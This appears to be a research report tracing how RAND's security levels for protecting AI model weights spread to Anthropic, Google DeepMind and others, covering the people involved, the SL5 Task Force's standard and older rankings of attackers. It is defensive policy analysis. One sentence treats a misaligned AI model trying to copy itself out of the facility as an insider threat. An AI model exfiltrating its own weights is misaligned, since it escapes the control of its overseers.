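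Ajay Karpur left RAND for Longview, a philanthropic funder, and leads its AI security grants, according to Longview's *Ajay Karpur*. Karpur previously worked on machine-learning infrastructure for biotechnology at Amazon's "moonshot lab", but Amazon isn't known to name RAND in its framework. Jeff Alstott was still running a RAND policy centre in April 2025, alongside a programme at the US National Science Foundation, according to SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), a biography on a Singaporean government site. The later careers of Yogev Bar-On and Henry Alexander Bradley are not publicly documented.

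### The authors' advice to Anthropic in 2023

Outside researchers could influence a developer without working for it. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had developed its ASL-3 security measures in consultation with the team behind a forthcoming RAND report on securing AI weights.

This is better evidence than any change of job, because a participant recorded at the time who advised the company and on what. The advice is also a likely source of some of the resemblances between Anthropic's policy and RAND's report, such as the phrase about thwarting "most opportunistic" attackers. But the advice concerned security measures, and Anthropic didn't put an SL number in its policy until February 2026. Anthropic also didn't say which authors it had consulted or what they had suggested. As with RAND's interviews, ideas could have passed in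 both directions.

### Irregular's work for developers

Through his firm, Lahav had more continuous contact with developers than the other authors did. He and Omer Nevo founded the firm as Pattern Labs in 2023, according to CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. It is now called Irregular. Holmes, in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hired the firm to test how people might misuse their models, for example in cyberattacks.

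Most of its known work for the three companies is of this kind:

- OpenAI cites the firm's evaluations in its system cards (the documents in which it describes a model's tests) for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, according to Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security*.
- Anthropic used the firm's SOLVE framework to assess the cyber risks of Claude 4, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.
- Google DeepMind researchers used its testing platform for a paper on AI's emerging cyberattack capabilities.

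Such tests help a developer decide whether a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold. RAND's levels help with the next decision, which is how well to protect the model, so a tester could do all this work without mentioning them.

The exception is Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (June 2025), a white paper on protecting models and users' data while a model is running. It explains how to use confidential computing, in which a processor works on data inside a sealed area of memory that even the machine's operating system can't read. The hardware also signs a proof of which code is running there. A developer could then run its model in a cloud company's data centre without giving that company access to the weights.

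One subsection is about SL4 and SL5. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain which attackers the two levels cover and note that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for both, where it is available. They then list what RAND requires of such a system:

- The sealed area has protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights is created and stored inside it.
- The code that runs there is fixed in advance, audited and signed, so that it can't leak the weights.

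They add that the owner of a dangerous model that needs SL4 or above may want to seal off the weights from the start of training, so that even its own staff can't access them directly.

The white paper therefore uses both RAND's labels and its measures, whereas Anthropic's policy contains only the label SL4. The paper, which carries Anthropic's name, explained SL4 eight months before the term appeared in the policy. It credits only the two companies, not individual writers, but the subsection more likely came from the firm than from Anthropic, since Lahav co-wrote RAND's report. The paper is the clearest known case of an outside firm using RAND's levels in work with a developer. Anthropic had already cited RAND's report in October 2024, so the paper can't have introduced the company to it, but it may have made the level numbers more familiar there.

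Google adopted RAND's scale in February 2025, and SiliconANGLE described the paper that cites Irregular as recent that September, so the citation is weak evidence that Irregular influenced Google DeepMind's adoption. Working with a firm whose chief executive helped write the scale also doesn't necessarily lead a developer to adopt it. OpenAI has repeatedly relied on such a firm but isn't known to use the scale in its framework.

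Irregular also has a commercial interest in the levels, because it sells AI security and benefits if its customers measure their security on a scale that its chief executive co-wrote. It has a reason to promote the levels and exaggerate their influence, so its description of the report as "helping to set the agenda for global AI security policy" is weak evidence on its own.

### Holden Karnofsky and Anthropic's use of SL4

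RAND lists Karnofsky among the people it thanks for "editing, reviewing, and strategic thinking", separately from the experts it consulted. It doesn't specify which of the three he did, but anyone in that group would probably have known RAND's security-level scale.

Karnofsky had co-founded and led Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and then studied AI companies' voluntary commitments as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, Fortune (2025) reported. He then led the development of the policy's version 3.0, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

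Karnofsky joined Anthropic three months after it first cited RAND's report, so his hiring does not explain that citation. He could have introduced the SL4 label, which first appeared in the company's policy thirteen months after he joined, when Anthropic rewrote the policy completely. But Anthropic also issued two smaller revisions while he was on staff, in March and May 2025, and neither is known to contain an SL number.

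The rewrite itself gave Anthropic a reason to use RAND's label, because the SL4 passages are addressed to the whole industry and other developers can't be expected to follow a recommendation that uses Anthropic's own ASL numbers. Anyone leading the revision would have needed a public scale, although someone who already knew RAND's report would have found one faster. Karnofsky's personal account of the new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, opens with the retreat from binding commitments, which was the more controversial change. It is unknown who wrote the SL4 passages.

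### Two former Anthropic trustees

Jason Matheny became head of RAND in July 2022 (RAND, 2022) and co-wrote its 2023 interim report with four others. He and Paul Christiano, who contributed to RAND's final report, were two of the first five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic gave the power to choose some of its directors, and eventually most of them.

The trustees could have raised security. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic gave "nation-state level security" for future models as an example of what the trustees might insist on, but wrote that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions. There is no evidence that either trustee helped write the Responsible Scaling Policy.

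Matheny and Christiano had both left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the company used RAND's terms. According to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. That was ten months before Anthropic cited the report and more than two years before it used SL4. Christiano left in April 2024, a month before RAND published the final report, to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Matheny's term overlapped with the year in which RAND's authors advised Anthropic, but Anthropic's security chief also contributed to the report, so the company probably didn't need a trustee to introduce it to RAND.

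Christiano also had links to OpenAI before and after the report. He led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021, and left before OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and probably before RAND began its project. At some point after October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, appointed him to its board. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees security practices across OpenAI. OpenAI isn't known to use RAND's levels, but if it adopts them later, it would be worth investigating whether Christiano influenced the decision.

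### Lennart Heim and Jeffrey Ladish

An older link between Anthropic and RAND is a 2022 essay by Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim, who later worked at RAND. It covered problems that information security might help to solve, including how AI companies could protect themselves against states. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, recalled that Anthropic's security team then consisted of Ladish and Ben Mann, both part-time.

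Ladish left Anthropic in 2022, before the company had a scaling policy and probably before RAND had started its report, so he can't have brought RAND's levels into the company as an employee. He could instead have influenced RAND through Heim, whom RAND thanks for help with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking. Heim had already thought about state attackers with Ladish, who knew Anthropic's defences from inside. But the idea that spies might steal valuable technology was not new in 2022, and their essay came before RAND's scale.

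Ladish later learned the scale from its authors. In a talk in February 2024, as head of the non-profit Palisade Research, he explained all five levels and said that conversations with the authors, especially Lahav and Nevo, had influenced his thinking a lot. The interim report was already public, and the final one came out three months after the talk. When he asked for a show of hands, almost everyone in the audience had heard of AI safety levels, which Anthropic uses, but far fewer had heard of security levels.

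Ladish also described SL4 slightly differently from RAND. He presented it partly as protection against some attacks by weaker states, whereas RAND defines it by the standard operations of leading states. A developer's employee who learned the scale only from such a talk might repeat this difference, which would be good evidence that the scale had spread by word of mouth. Neither Google nor Anthropic repeats it in its framework.

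### Whether a small profession explains the links

Few people work on the security of advanced AI, and they tend to change jobs within the same group of organisations. Links between RAND and the developers would therefore exist even if nobody had brought a term from one to the other. For example, Karson Elmgren has worked at both RAND and OpenAI, according to IAPS's *Karson Elmgren*. The biography gives no dates and mentions no work on a safety framework, so this link doesn't help explain how RAND's levels reached AI developers.

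A rough calculation shows how easily such links arise. RAND's report lists 37 people as authors, contributors, helpers or reviewers, and Google's first framework lists 41, which makes about 1,500 possible pairs across the two lists. If only one pair in 500 had worked together (an invented figure, and probably a low one for such a small field), we would expect about three pairs of former colleagues. The chance of finding at least one would be about 95 per cent if the pairs were independent. RAND also sought out experts from AI companies, which makes links to those companies even more likely.

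One way to answer this objection is to check whether the developers with the most links are also the ones that use RAND's terms.

| Developer | Documented links to people behind RAND's report | RAND's terms in its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Advice from the authors in 2023; Clinton and Karnofsky on staff; Matheny and Christiano as trustees; Irregular | Report cited October 2024; SL4 from February 2026 |
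| Google DeepMind | Bolina named in both documents; Nevo formerly at Google; Irregular | Comparison with RAND's levels from May 2024; RAND's scale from February 2025 |
| OpenAI | Irregular; Christiano as former employee and later Foundation board member; Karnofsky as former board member | None found |
| Amazon | Karpur as former employee | None found |
| Magic | None found | Report cited, no levels |

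The number of links is a poor guide to which developers drew on RAND's work, and when. Anthropic has the most links but adopted the level numbers later than Google. OpenAI has several links but no known borrowing, while Magic cites RAND without any known link. The table is also biased, because large and well-known companies have more employees whose careers are public. With only five developers, it can't rule out that these links mattered in one or two cases.

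More specific evidence could settle an individual case. Dated drafts might show who added "RAND SL4" to Anthropic's policy, or that person might explain where they learned the term. It would also help if one person had worked on two developers' policies in turn and RAND's labels had appeared in each soon after that person arrived. Anthropic's 2023 statement about consulting RAND's authors is nearly this specific about its security measures, but no developer has published a comparable account of how it came to use the labels.

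## Conferences and working groups on AI security

Talks on AI security were making RAND's security levels familiar by early 2024, and in May 2025 one speaker assumed that most of her audience had read the report. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI also helped the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group formed in March 2025, turn RAND's highest level into a draft standard. Google and Anthropic had both cited RAND before the group existed, so it can't have started their use of RAND's work, though it may have deepened it.

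### What speakers expected their audiences to know

Jeffrey Ladish, formerly of Anthropic's security team, explained RAND's security levels in February 2024 at EA Global: Bay Area, an effective altruism conference. Far fewer of his listeners had heard of them than of AI safety levels. In the published version of the talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he called RAND's ten-page interim report the most exciting thing he had seen in the past year and offered to hold a reading party for the full report. He praised the people working on the problem at RAND and at Pattern Labs, Dan Lahav's firm, and said that without RAND's roadmap it would be very hard to know what to do.

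Some of the audience probably worked for developers, because Ladish said that people in the room had much more experience than he did of defending AI companies. Someone at Google could have learned of RAND's scale from the talk, which took place three months before Google first compared its security levels with RAND's, but only the timing links the talk to that comparison.

Ladish also mentioned that about 100 people had met at DEF CON, a large hacker convention, and that Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, had run a reading group to train security engineers. Ladish doesn't say what the group read, but Clinton very probably contributed to RAND's report and could easily have shared its ideas there before publication.

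Fifteen months later, Lisa Thiergart assumed her listeners knew more. In *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk given a year to the day after RAND announced its final report, she said that "most people have probably read this report at this point", but still explained SL1, SL3 and SL5 in a sentence each. Her audience seems to have been mostly people in policy and research, since she closed with advice for policymakers, security specialists and governance researchers, and urged those who could to join a developer's security team.

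The two talks are poor evidence of how fast the terms spread, because Ladish counted raised hands, Thiergart guessed, and their audiences were different. More people were also likely to know the levels in 2025 simply because RAND had published the full report between the talks.

Both speakers used the levels to rate AI developers. Ladish's "informed guess" was that most were between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few might be starting on parts of SL4 and some were much lower. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly.

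The estimates have changed little since. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic disputed the result, saying that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. Three similar estimates over almost three years might mean that the companies made little progress, that the judges became stricter, or that nobody outside a company can place it more precisely than "around SL3".

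Anthropic's definitions allow such disputes. Faisal reports that in August 2026 the company described sophisticated insiders as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. RAND's SL3 covers insiders without that exception, so Anthropic could meet its own security standard and still not meet SL3.

Grading companies on RAND's scale gives them a reason to learn it even if they would rather use another, because they have to respond in its terms. Grading also leads people to treat the levels as requirements. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), a news account of the same reviews, describes SL3 as a "required" standard, although RAND warned against treating its levels as a standard.

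No current employee of a developer is known to have used the levels in a public talk. This is weak evidence about what employees say in private, because a security chief who publicly announced that the company was at SL2 would tell attackers how much effort they needed and give critics a number to quote.

### How the SL5 Task Force formed and grew

In her talk, Thiergart introduced the SL5 Task Force, which she said she and Philip Reiner were "quietly running". Reiner heads the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank that hosted the group. She said the task force aimed to create the "optionality" for American developers to deploy SL5 within three years. The group wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 quickly once they decide to, but isn't asking them to decide now.

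Thiergart argued that SL5, unlike the levels below it, requires companies and government to work together. That would explain why a cross-industry group formed around the top level and not around SL3, which a company can pursue alone. Ladish had suggested in 2024 that people in the field might draw up a roadmap to reach SL5 sooner than the five years he cited from RAND's interim report, and Nevo proposed a national effort toward SL5 the same year the Task Force began.

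The group grew quickly, although its published figures don't all count the same people:

- Thiergart described it in May 2025 as a group of around 40.
- According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it had about 50 participants in two tracks, one for executives and one for technical staff.
- By March 2026, the technical track alone had 100 people, according to the group's *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

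The Task Force's executive track brings together decision-makers from AI developers, national security officials, data-centre operators and chip providers, who steer the work and identify obstacles. In the technical track, developers' security engineers join government specialists and hardware engineers in working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. The Task Force took RAND's finished scale as given and asked its members how to build what the top level requires, whereas RAND had asked experts to correct a draft.

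The group has since become more of a separate organisation. In 2026 it was writing standards, building prototypes and advising AI developers, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, a short Foresight Institute profile that still lists Thiergart at the Institute for Security and Technology. A profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, also titled *Lisa Thiergart*, lists her work there as a past role and describes her as founder and chief executive of Security Level 5, an "AI Security Tech Lab".

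### Who took part from the developers

The Task Force thanks 19 people by name in its standard, five of whom list an AI developer as their current employer. Four are at Anthropic: Jarrah Bloomfield, Keri Warr, Paul Crowley and Clinton, who is now listed as deputy chief information security officer. The fifth is Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer.

Three more, Vijay Bolina, Phil Venables and Eric Grosse, once held senior security posts at Google or Google DeepMind. Two others, including co-founder Omer Nevo, work at Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs). Clinton, Bolina and Venables were also among the experts RAND thanked in 2024, so the Task Force partly drew on the same group, and these three must already have known the scale.

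OpenAI isn't known to use RAND's levels in its framework, but Stuckey, its head of security, has worked on the standard, which is built around SL5. The levels' absence from the framework therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's security team is unaware of them.

Developers' needs also shaped the work. Thiergart advised outside specialists to work on what the technical leads of developers' security teams say they need. In her talk, she also listed several ways in which government practice doesn't suit AI companies: many of their technical staff are not US citizens, government clearances take too long, strict compartmentalisation would slow research too much, and few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

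The standard addresses most of these complaints. The Task Force proposes five private tiers of vetting in place of government clearances, with a disclosure form modelled on the one used for US clearances. The standard allows remote offices, for instance in San Francisco, if they meet the same physical requirements as the data centre. It also separates the machines that hold the weights from a wider research network, where staff and AI models can try out code that hasn't gone through full human review.

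Most of the Task Force's participants, more than 80 people, are anonymous. The Task Force names only those who wished to be acknowledged, describes the list as unfinished, and does not list participating companies. One of the standard's six authors appears only as "Guy". No current employee of Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon is on the list, but any of these companies may have sent people. The group also keeps no public record of who proposed which measure, so readers can't tell whether a control came from Anthropic's engineers or a retired intelligence official. As with RAND's report, being acknowledged doesn't imply endorsing the contents.

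### From one level to 43 controls

The Task Force published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026 and updated the web edition in June. The standard takes the SL5 label from RAND and repeats RAND's definition nearly word for word. Its description of the attacker uses RAND's figures for OC5, a category in RAND's ranking of attackers.

RAND listed its security measures in its own words. The Task Force instead wrote an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue from which US government agencies choose their security controls. NIST writes many of these controls as sentences with blanks for each organisation to fill in. One reads, in essence, "employ access control vestibules at [locations]". A vestibule is a small space between two interlocking doors, and the Task Force requires one at every entrance and exit of the areas that handle protected information. Where filling in blanks isn't enough,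 the Task Force adds its own guidance.

The Task Force gives three reasons for this choice: high-security organisations already rely on the catalogue, those that use it can adopt the overlay easily, and the format shows exactly what SL5 adds to existing requirements. The choice also puts RAND's top level into terms that auditors and agencies already use.

The standard contains 43 controls across 10 families, the headings under which NIST groups them.

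| Family | Controls | An example of what the Task Force asks for |
|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | No connection between the SL5 network and outside networks |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Inspection of critical hardware for tampering |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Contracts that specify security features before a chip's design is final |
| System and information integrity | 5 | AI chips that run only signed code |
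| Access control | 4 | Two people's approval for operations on the weights |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Shielding against leaked electronic signals |
| Personnel security | 3 | Five tiers of vetting |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only tested, approved software beside the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | AI chips that prove their identity before exchanging data |
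| Program management | 1 | A programme against insider threats |

Ten of the 43 controls mainly refer the reader to NIST's existing guidance on supply chains, with a sentence or two of detail. The Task Force deliberately left the list incomplete. It began with measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, because a company that wants SL5 in 2028 or 2029 would have to start on them now. It plans to build the full version on the Defense Department's Impact Level 6 and the requirements behind it. A separate chapter on construction, which has no direct equivalent in NIST's catalogue, adapts the rules for the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence.

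The Task Force's standard covers the theft of weights, as RAND's 2024 scale does, but also the protection of research know-how, the prevention of sabotage and the availability of systems. The Task Force counts a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself outside the facility as a kind of insider, but leaves measures specific to such models for later versions.

### One control in detail: the cap on outgoing data

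Control SC-7(10) shows how the overlay works. NIST's text requires an organisation to prevent the exfiltration (unauthorised removal) of information and to test for it at a frequency the organisation chooses. NIST suggests many techniques, but most depend on noticing suspicious traffic, and an OC5 attacker may be skilled enough to go unnoticed.

The Task Force therefore adds a limit that works even when nobody notices the theft. The weights sit in a Weight Enclave, an isolated part of the developer's network that contains only the systems that need direct access to them. Hardware at the enclave's boundary caps how much data can leave per second. The time needed to steal the weights is then at least their size divided by the cap.

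A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte (eight bits), would take up eight trillion bits. Over an ordinary fast connection of a billion bits per second, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours. With a cap of 250,000 bits per second, copying it would take about 370 days, even if the thief used the entire connection.

The same cap applies to the model's useful output. At about four bytes per token, 250,000 bits per second allows nearly 8,000 tokens per second. That is plenty for a team of researchers reading answers, but about a hundred AI agents writing 80 tokens a second each would use all of it. The limit matters because the Task Force's main use case for SL5 is a company whose models do most of its AI research.

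The Task Force suggests several ways to save capacity. A developer can put the systems that need the most data inside the enclave, remove the model's working notes from its answers before sending them out, or combine many results into one. The model inside can also send out only a general plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside carries out. Staff have to carry encrypted storage devices between sites to transfer anything larger than the cap allows. This could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres, a problem the Task Force lists among its main open questions.

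The control depends on the model being much larger than the output it needs to send, and the Task Force says that a developer needs other controls if it isn't. A thief who could use a compressed copy half the size would need only half the time to steal it. The Task Force gives no figure for the cap, which depends on the size of the model and the expected attacker, and lets the developer decide how often to test.

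RAND had already listed such a cap among its measures for SL4. The Task Force added reasoning about how to work within the cap, which a developer's engineers would need and would be best able to supply.

### Whether the meetings changed what developers publish

Most of this activity came too late to explain the first borrowings.

| Date | Meeting or document | What Google and Anthropic had already published |
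|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Ladish's talk | Anthropic: a mention of RAND's forthcoming report |
| March 2025 | Start of the SL5 Task Force | Google: RAND's scale, used for its own recommendations. Anthropic: a citation of the final report |
| May 2025 | Thiergart's talk | The same |
| March 2026 | SL5 standard, version 0.1 | Anthropic: a recommendation of SL4 for the whole industry |

The Task Force could plausibly have influenced only one change, Anthropic's first use of an SL number, in February 2026. At least four Anthropic employees took part in the Task Force at some point before the standard appeared in March 2026, and the Task Force had released preliminary recommendations in November 2025. Those four would have become used to RAND's numbers over months of work on SL5. But Anthropic's white paper with Pattern Labs, or Holden Karnofsky's earlier work on RAND's report, could explain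 the change just as well.

Judging by the two companies' frameworks, the Task Force seems to have had little influence on policy. Its main argument for SL5 is that a developer approaching fully automated AI research would need it, but Google and Anthropic both recommend SL4 for roughly that capability. Google kept this recommendation when it revised its framework in April 2026, and Anthropic kept its own in July, four months after its employees helped write a standard for SL5. The companies may think SL4 is enough. They may also see no point in recommending SL5 because they regard it as unattainable for now, which would be consistent with the Task Force's own target of 2028 or 2029.

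No developer is known to have committed to the standard. The group emphasizes "optionality", so developers can easily take part without promising anything, and the Task Force expects version 0.1, a draft, to change considerably. A commitment would also be hard to check, because the current draft has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its buildings. The Task Force lists whether that gives meaningful assurance as an open question.

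Developers may have gone further with RAND's security levels in practice than their published frameworks show. MATS describes Thiergart's team as building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. On a related page, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, MATS invites researchers to test the physical security of one and to work on isolating its network. MATS doesn't name the developers on either page. If their engineers are helping to build to SL5 specifications, they are using RAND's top level in more detail than any published framework does.

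## Whether developers could have reached the levels on their own

A developer's framework could resemble RAND's scale even if the scale had never reached the company through a report, an employee or a working group. Security teams were ranking attackers by strength long before 2024, and governments pressed the large developers to protect their model weights at about the same time. A company whose policy has rising capability thresholds also needs rising levels of protection, and the natural way to describe each level is by the strongest attacker it should stop. Competent teams working separately under these conditions would probably write similar scales.

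If developers devised their scales independently, the scales should mostly agree on obvious points, such as putting amateurs at the bottom and states at the top, and differ on arbitrary ones, such as the number of levels, their boundaries and their names. Most of the frameworks fit this pattern, except those that cite RAND and, probably, Microsoft's.

### Anthropic's policy of September 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy looks like the best case for independent arrival. It took effect on 19 September 2023, when RAND's report was still forthcoming, and Anthropic already matched security to classes of attacker:

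- ASL-2, for the models of the time, meant security against "opportunistic attackers".
- ASL-3 meant that non-state attackers were unlikely to be able to steal the weights, and that states could not do so "without significant expense".
- ASL-4, which was only a sketch, meant that theft would be prohibitively costly for states, even with help from many employees and from the model itself.

But the policy was not independent of RAND's work. In an appendix, Anthropic wrote that it had based its summaries of the ASL-2 and ASL-3 measures on the forthcoming report by Nevo, Lahav and others. The policy's wording often matches the benchmark lists that RAND published eight months later.

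| Levels | Anthropic, September 2023 | RAND, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 and SL2 | "Vendor and supplier security must be regularly reviewed" | "Review of vendor and supplier security" |
| ASL-2 and SL2 | "mandatory external reviews" | "Mandatory external reviews" |
| ASL-3 and SL3 | Limits on "the number of inferences for each set of credentials" | "Limitations on the number of inferences using the same credentials" |
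| ASL-3 and SL3 | "enforce security through code, limiting reliance on manual compliance" | "Enforcement of security policies through code rather than manual compliance" |
| ASL-3 and SL3 | "Model interactions that could bypass monitoring must be avoided" | "Avoiding model interactions that bypass monitoring or constraints" |
| ASL-3 and SL3 | "Effective honeypots should be set up" | "Placement of effective honeypots" |

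Two security teams are very unlikely to come up with so many of the same phrases independently, though any team might think of honeypots (decoys that reveal an intruder). Anthropic's staff must have seen a draft of RAND's measures or heard them in detail. The level numbers match too, so RAND had probably sorted many of its measures into levels by September 2023. RAND may also have moved some measures later to fit Anthropic's policy.

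Anthropic's and RAND's lists aren't identical. At ASL-3, Anthropic asked for compliance with SLSA, the supply-chain standard, and for devices that run only approved software. RAND left comparable measures until SL4. Anthropic also wanted an insider-risk programme at ASL-2, one level earlier than RAND.

Anthropic is more likely to have devised the ranking of attackers itself. It credits RAND with the measures but not with the classes of attacker. It modelled its safety levels loosely on biosafety levels, and wrote the policy in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR) were developing. Its scale also differs from RAND's at both ends. ASL-1 requires no security, whereas SL1 has a list of basic measures. Anthropic's sketch of ASL-4 combines confidential computing, which RAND first asks for at SL4, with protection like that for top-secret intelligence, which RAND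 leaves until SL5.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic did not draw up its list of attackers independently of RAND. Its examples of non-state attackers were hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial espionage. RAND gives the same three for OC3 and adds disgruntled employees. People who exchanged drafts of security measures had probably also discussed which attackers the measures should stop.

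Anthropic's description of attackers moved closer to RAND's after the final report came out. In 2023 it wrote only of "opportunistic attackers", and the fuller phrase that echoes RAND's SL2 appeared by October 2024. By then Anthropic also distinguished states' untargeted operations from those aimed at Anthropic itself, where before it had treated states as a single class. It probably took the fuller phrase from RAND, and perhaps the distinction between state operations too. It also kept its older boundary between state and non-state attackers, and in a later edition it still tests whether a model is "highly protected against non-state attackers".

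### What RAND took from developers

Developers' policies also influenced RAND's report. RAND cites Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's December 2023 framework in its introduction, and later gives such policies as one reason for arranging its recommendations in levels. It chose levels even though, as it notes, general security frameworks such as NIST's had been moving away from them and towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. Developers' policies rose in steps, so a scale that did the same would be more useful to them. Anthropic may therefore have influenced the form of RAND's scale, even though RAND supplied most of the measures in Anthropic's policy.

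The agreement between Anthropic's policy and RAND's report is therefore partly circular, and the two are not fully independent support for the same ideas. Anthropic based its measures on RAND's draft, and RAND then wrote that its levels aligned with existing voluntary policies, of which it cited only two.

RAND also drew on Microsoft's 2022 guide to how machine-learning systems fail and cited a chapter on understanding adversaries from a 2020 book by Google engineers. Both companies therefore had staff writing about attackers before RAND began its project. RAND doesn't credit either work for its five classes or five levels.

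### Older rankings of attackers

A developer could also have taken its ranking from the sources that RAND's authors knew. One candidate is IEC 62443, the standard for industrial control systems such as those in factories and power stations. According to PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, its levels run from SL 0 to SL 4, and the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation define each level above the first. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, a manufacturer's guide, gives typical attackers for each level.

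Another is a January 2013 ranking of cyber threats by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Its six tiers form three pairs. Attackers in the lowest pair mainly exploit known flaws, those in the middle pair can discover new ones, and those in the top pair can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in otherwise well-protected systems.

The rows below match the three rankings only roughly.

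| Attacker | IEC 62443 | Defense Science Board, 2013 | RAND, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless or accidental | SL 1: no attack skills | None | None |
| Amateur | SL 2: simple means, generic skills, few resources | Tier I: uses other people's malicious code | OC1: one person, up to $1,000 |
| Skilled individual | SL 2 | Tier II: builds tools to exploit known flaws | OC2: one professional, up to $10,000 |
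| Organised group | SL 3: sophisticated means, specialist skills, moderate resources | Tiers III and IV: find new flaws, with larger teams at Tier IV | OC3: ten professionals and up to $1 million, or an insider |
| State | SL 4: high motivation, teams from several disciplines | Tier V: tampers with products before they reach the target | OC4: 100 people, up to $10 million |
| State using all its means | SL 4 | Tier VI: combines hacking with spies and military power, at scale | OC5: 1,000 people, up to $1 billion |
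| Does RAND cite it? | Yes, as an example of a prescriptive standard | Not in its main chapters | |

RAND mentions three standards with numbered levels: IEC 62443, SLSA and FIPS 140-3 (for cryptographic hardware). It says its own benchmarks are closer to their prescriptive approach than to NIST's flexible one, but doesn't say it took the letters "SL" from any of them. The chapter defining its classes of attacker cites only STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about cyber threats. RAND's researchers may still have known the Defense Science Board's tiers, since several experts they consulted had worked in national security.

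The Board had already dealt with some of the same problems. It noted that strong attackers use the least advanced method that will work, to avoid exposing their best techniques. Classifying operations rather than organisations, as RAND does, is one way to handle this. The Board thought that good defences could stop Tiers I and II, but that nobody could fully defend a system against Tiers V and VI, so the United States would also have to deter such attacks. One of its examples was a Soviet operation that altered 16 IBM typewriters in American diplomatic missions between 1976 and 1984 so that they transmitted what staff typed. RAND's cautious wording for SL5 reflects a similar doubt about whether defences can stop the strongest attackers.

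A security team that knew either ranking could have written a sensible scale for model weights without RAND. Even a team that knew neither would probably have agreed with RAND about the weaker attackers, because there is plenty of evidence about them. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said there are tens of thousands of examples of OC1 and OC2 attacks every year, but huge uncertainty about the highest classes, where each team has to rely more on its own judgement.

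Two features of RAND's scale appear in neither older ranking, so they are better evidence that developers borrowed from RAND. The scale puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates, and it divides states' operations by priority. The Board's top tier covers states that can run many complex operations at once, whereas OC5 covers the handful of operations to which a state gives the most resources.

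RAND also made an error in its requirements for SL5. They ask for a hardware enclosure that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but that standard has only four levels. The same error in a developer's framework would be hard to explain except by copying, but no framework is known to repeat it.

Everyday threat modelling, in which a security team lists who might attack and how, is harder to separate from RAND's influence. In December 2023, VentureBeat reported that Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, was concerned about opportunistic criminals, terrorist groups and "highly-resourced nation-state operations". Any security chief might list the same attackers. But the article also covered RAND's interim report, Clinton had very probably contributed to RAND's work, and RAND's final report uses nearly the same phrase about states. The wording could have come from Clinton, the journalist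 or RAND.

### Government commitments on model weights

Governments gave even developers who had not heard of RAND a reason to write about weight security. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others made voluntary commitments at the White House to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs required it, to set up programmes for detecting insider threats, and to keep the weights in a suitably secure environment.

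Several companies then repeated the language of these commitments. Anthropic used it in its September 2023 policy and called its security measures a superset of what it had promised. Meta limited access to those "whose job function requires" it, as VentureBeat reported, and OpenAI wrote in October 2023 that it was investing in "insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights. These companies used similar words because they had signed the same document, and RAND need not have been involved. The commitments probably also explain why Anthropic wanted an insider-risk programme at ASL-2, since it had already promised one for its existing models.

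In October 2023, a US executive order, since revoked, required developers of powerful models to tell the government who held the weights and how they were protected. The same month, the British government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, which covered the security of weights and "responsible capability scaling", the practice of tying safeguards to a model's capabilities. Google used that term in its May 2024 framework and cited the British paper, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI, in that order, as sources for it. It cited RAND separately, in the table of security levels.

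At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers repeated the White House promise about weights and agreed to publish frameworks in time for the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its first framework on 3 February 2025, and Google published the second version of its framework a day later. Both came several months after RAND's final report, but the summit deadline is enough to explain their timing.

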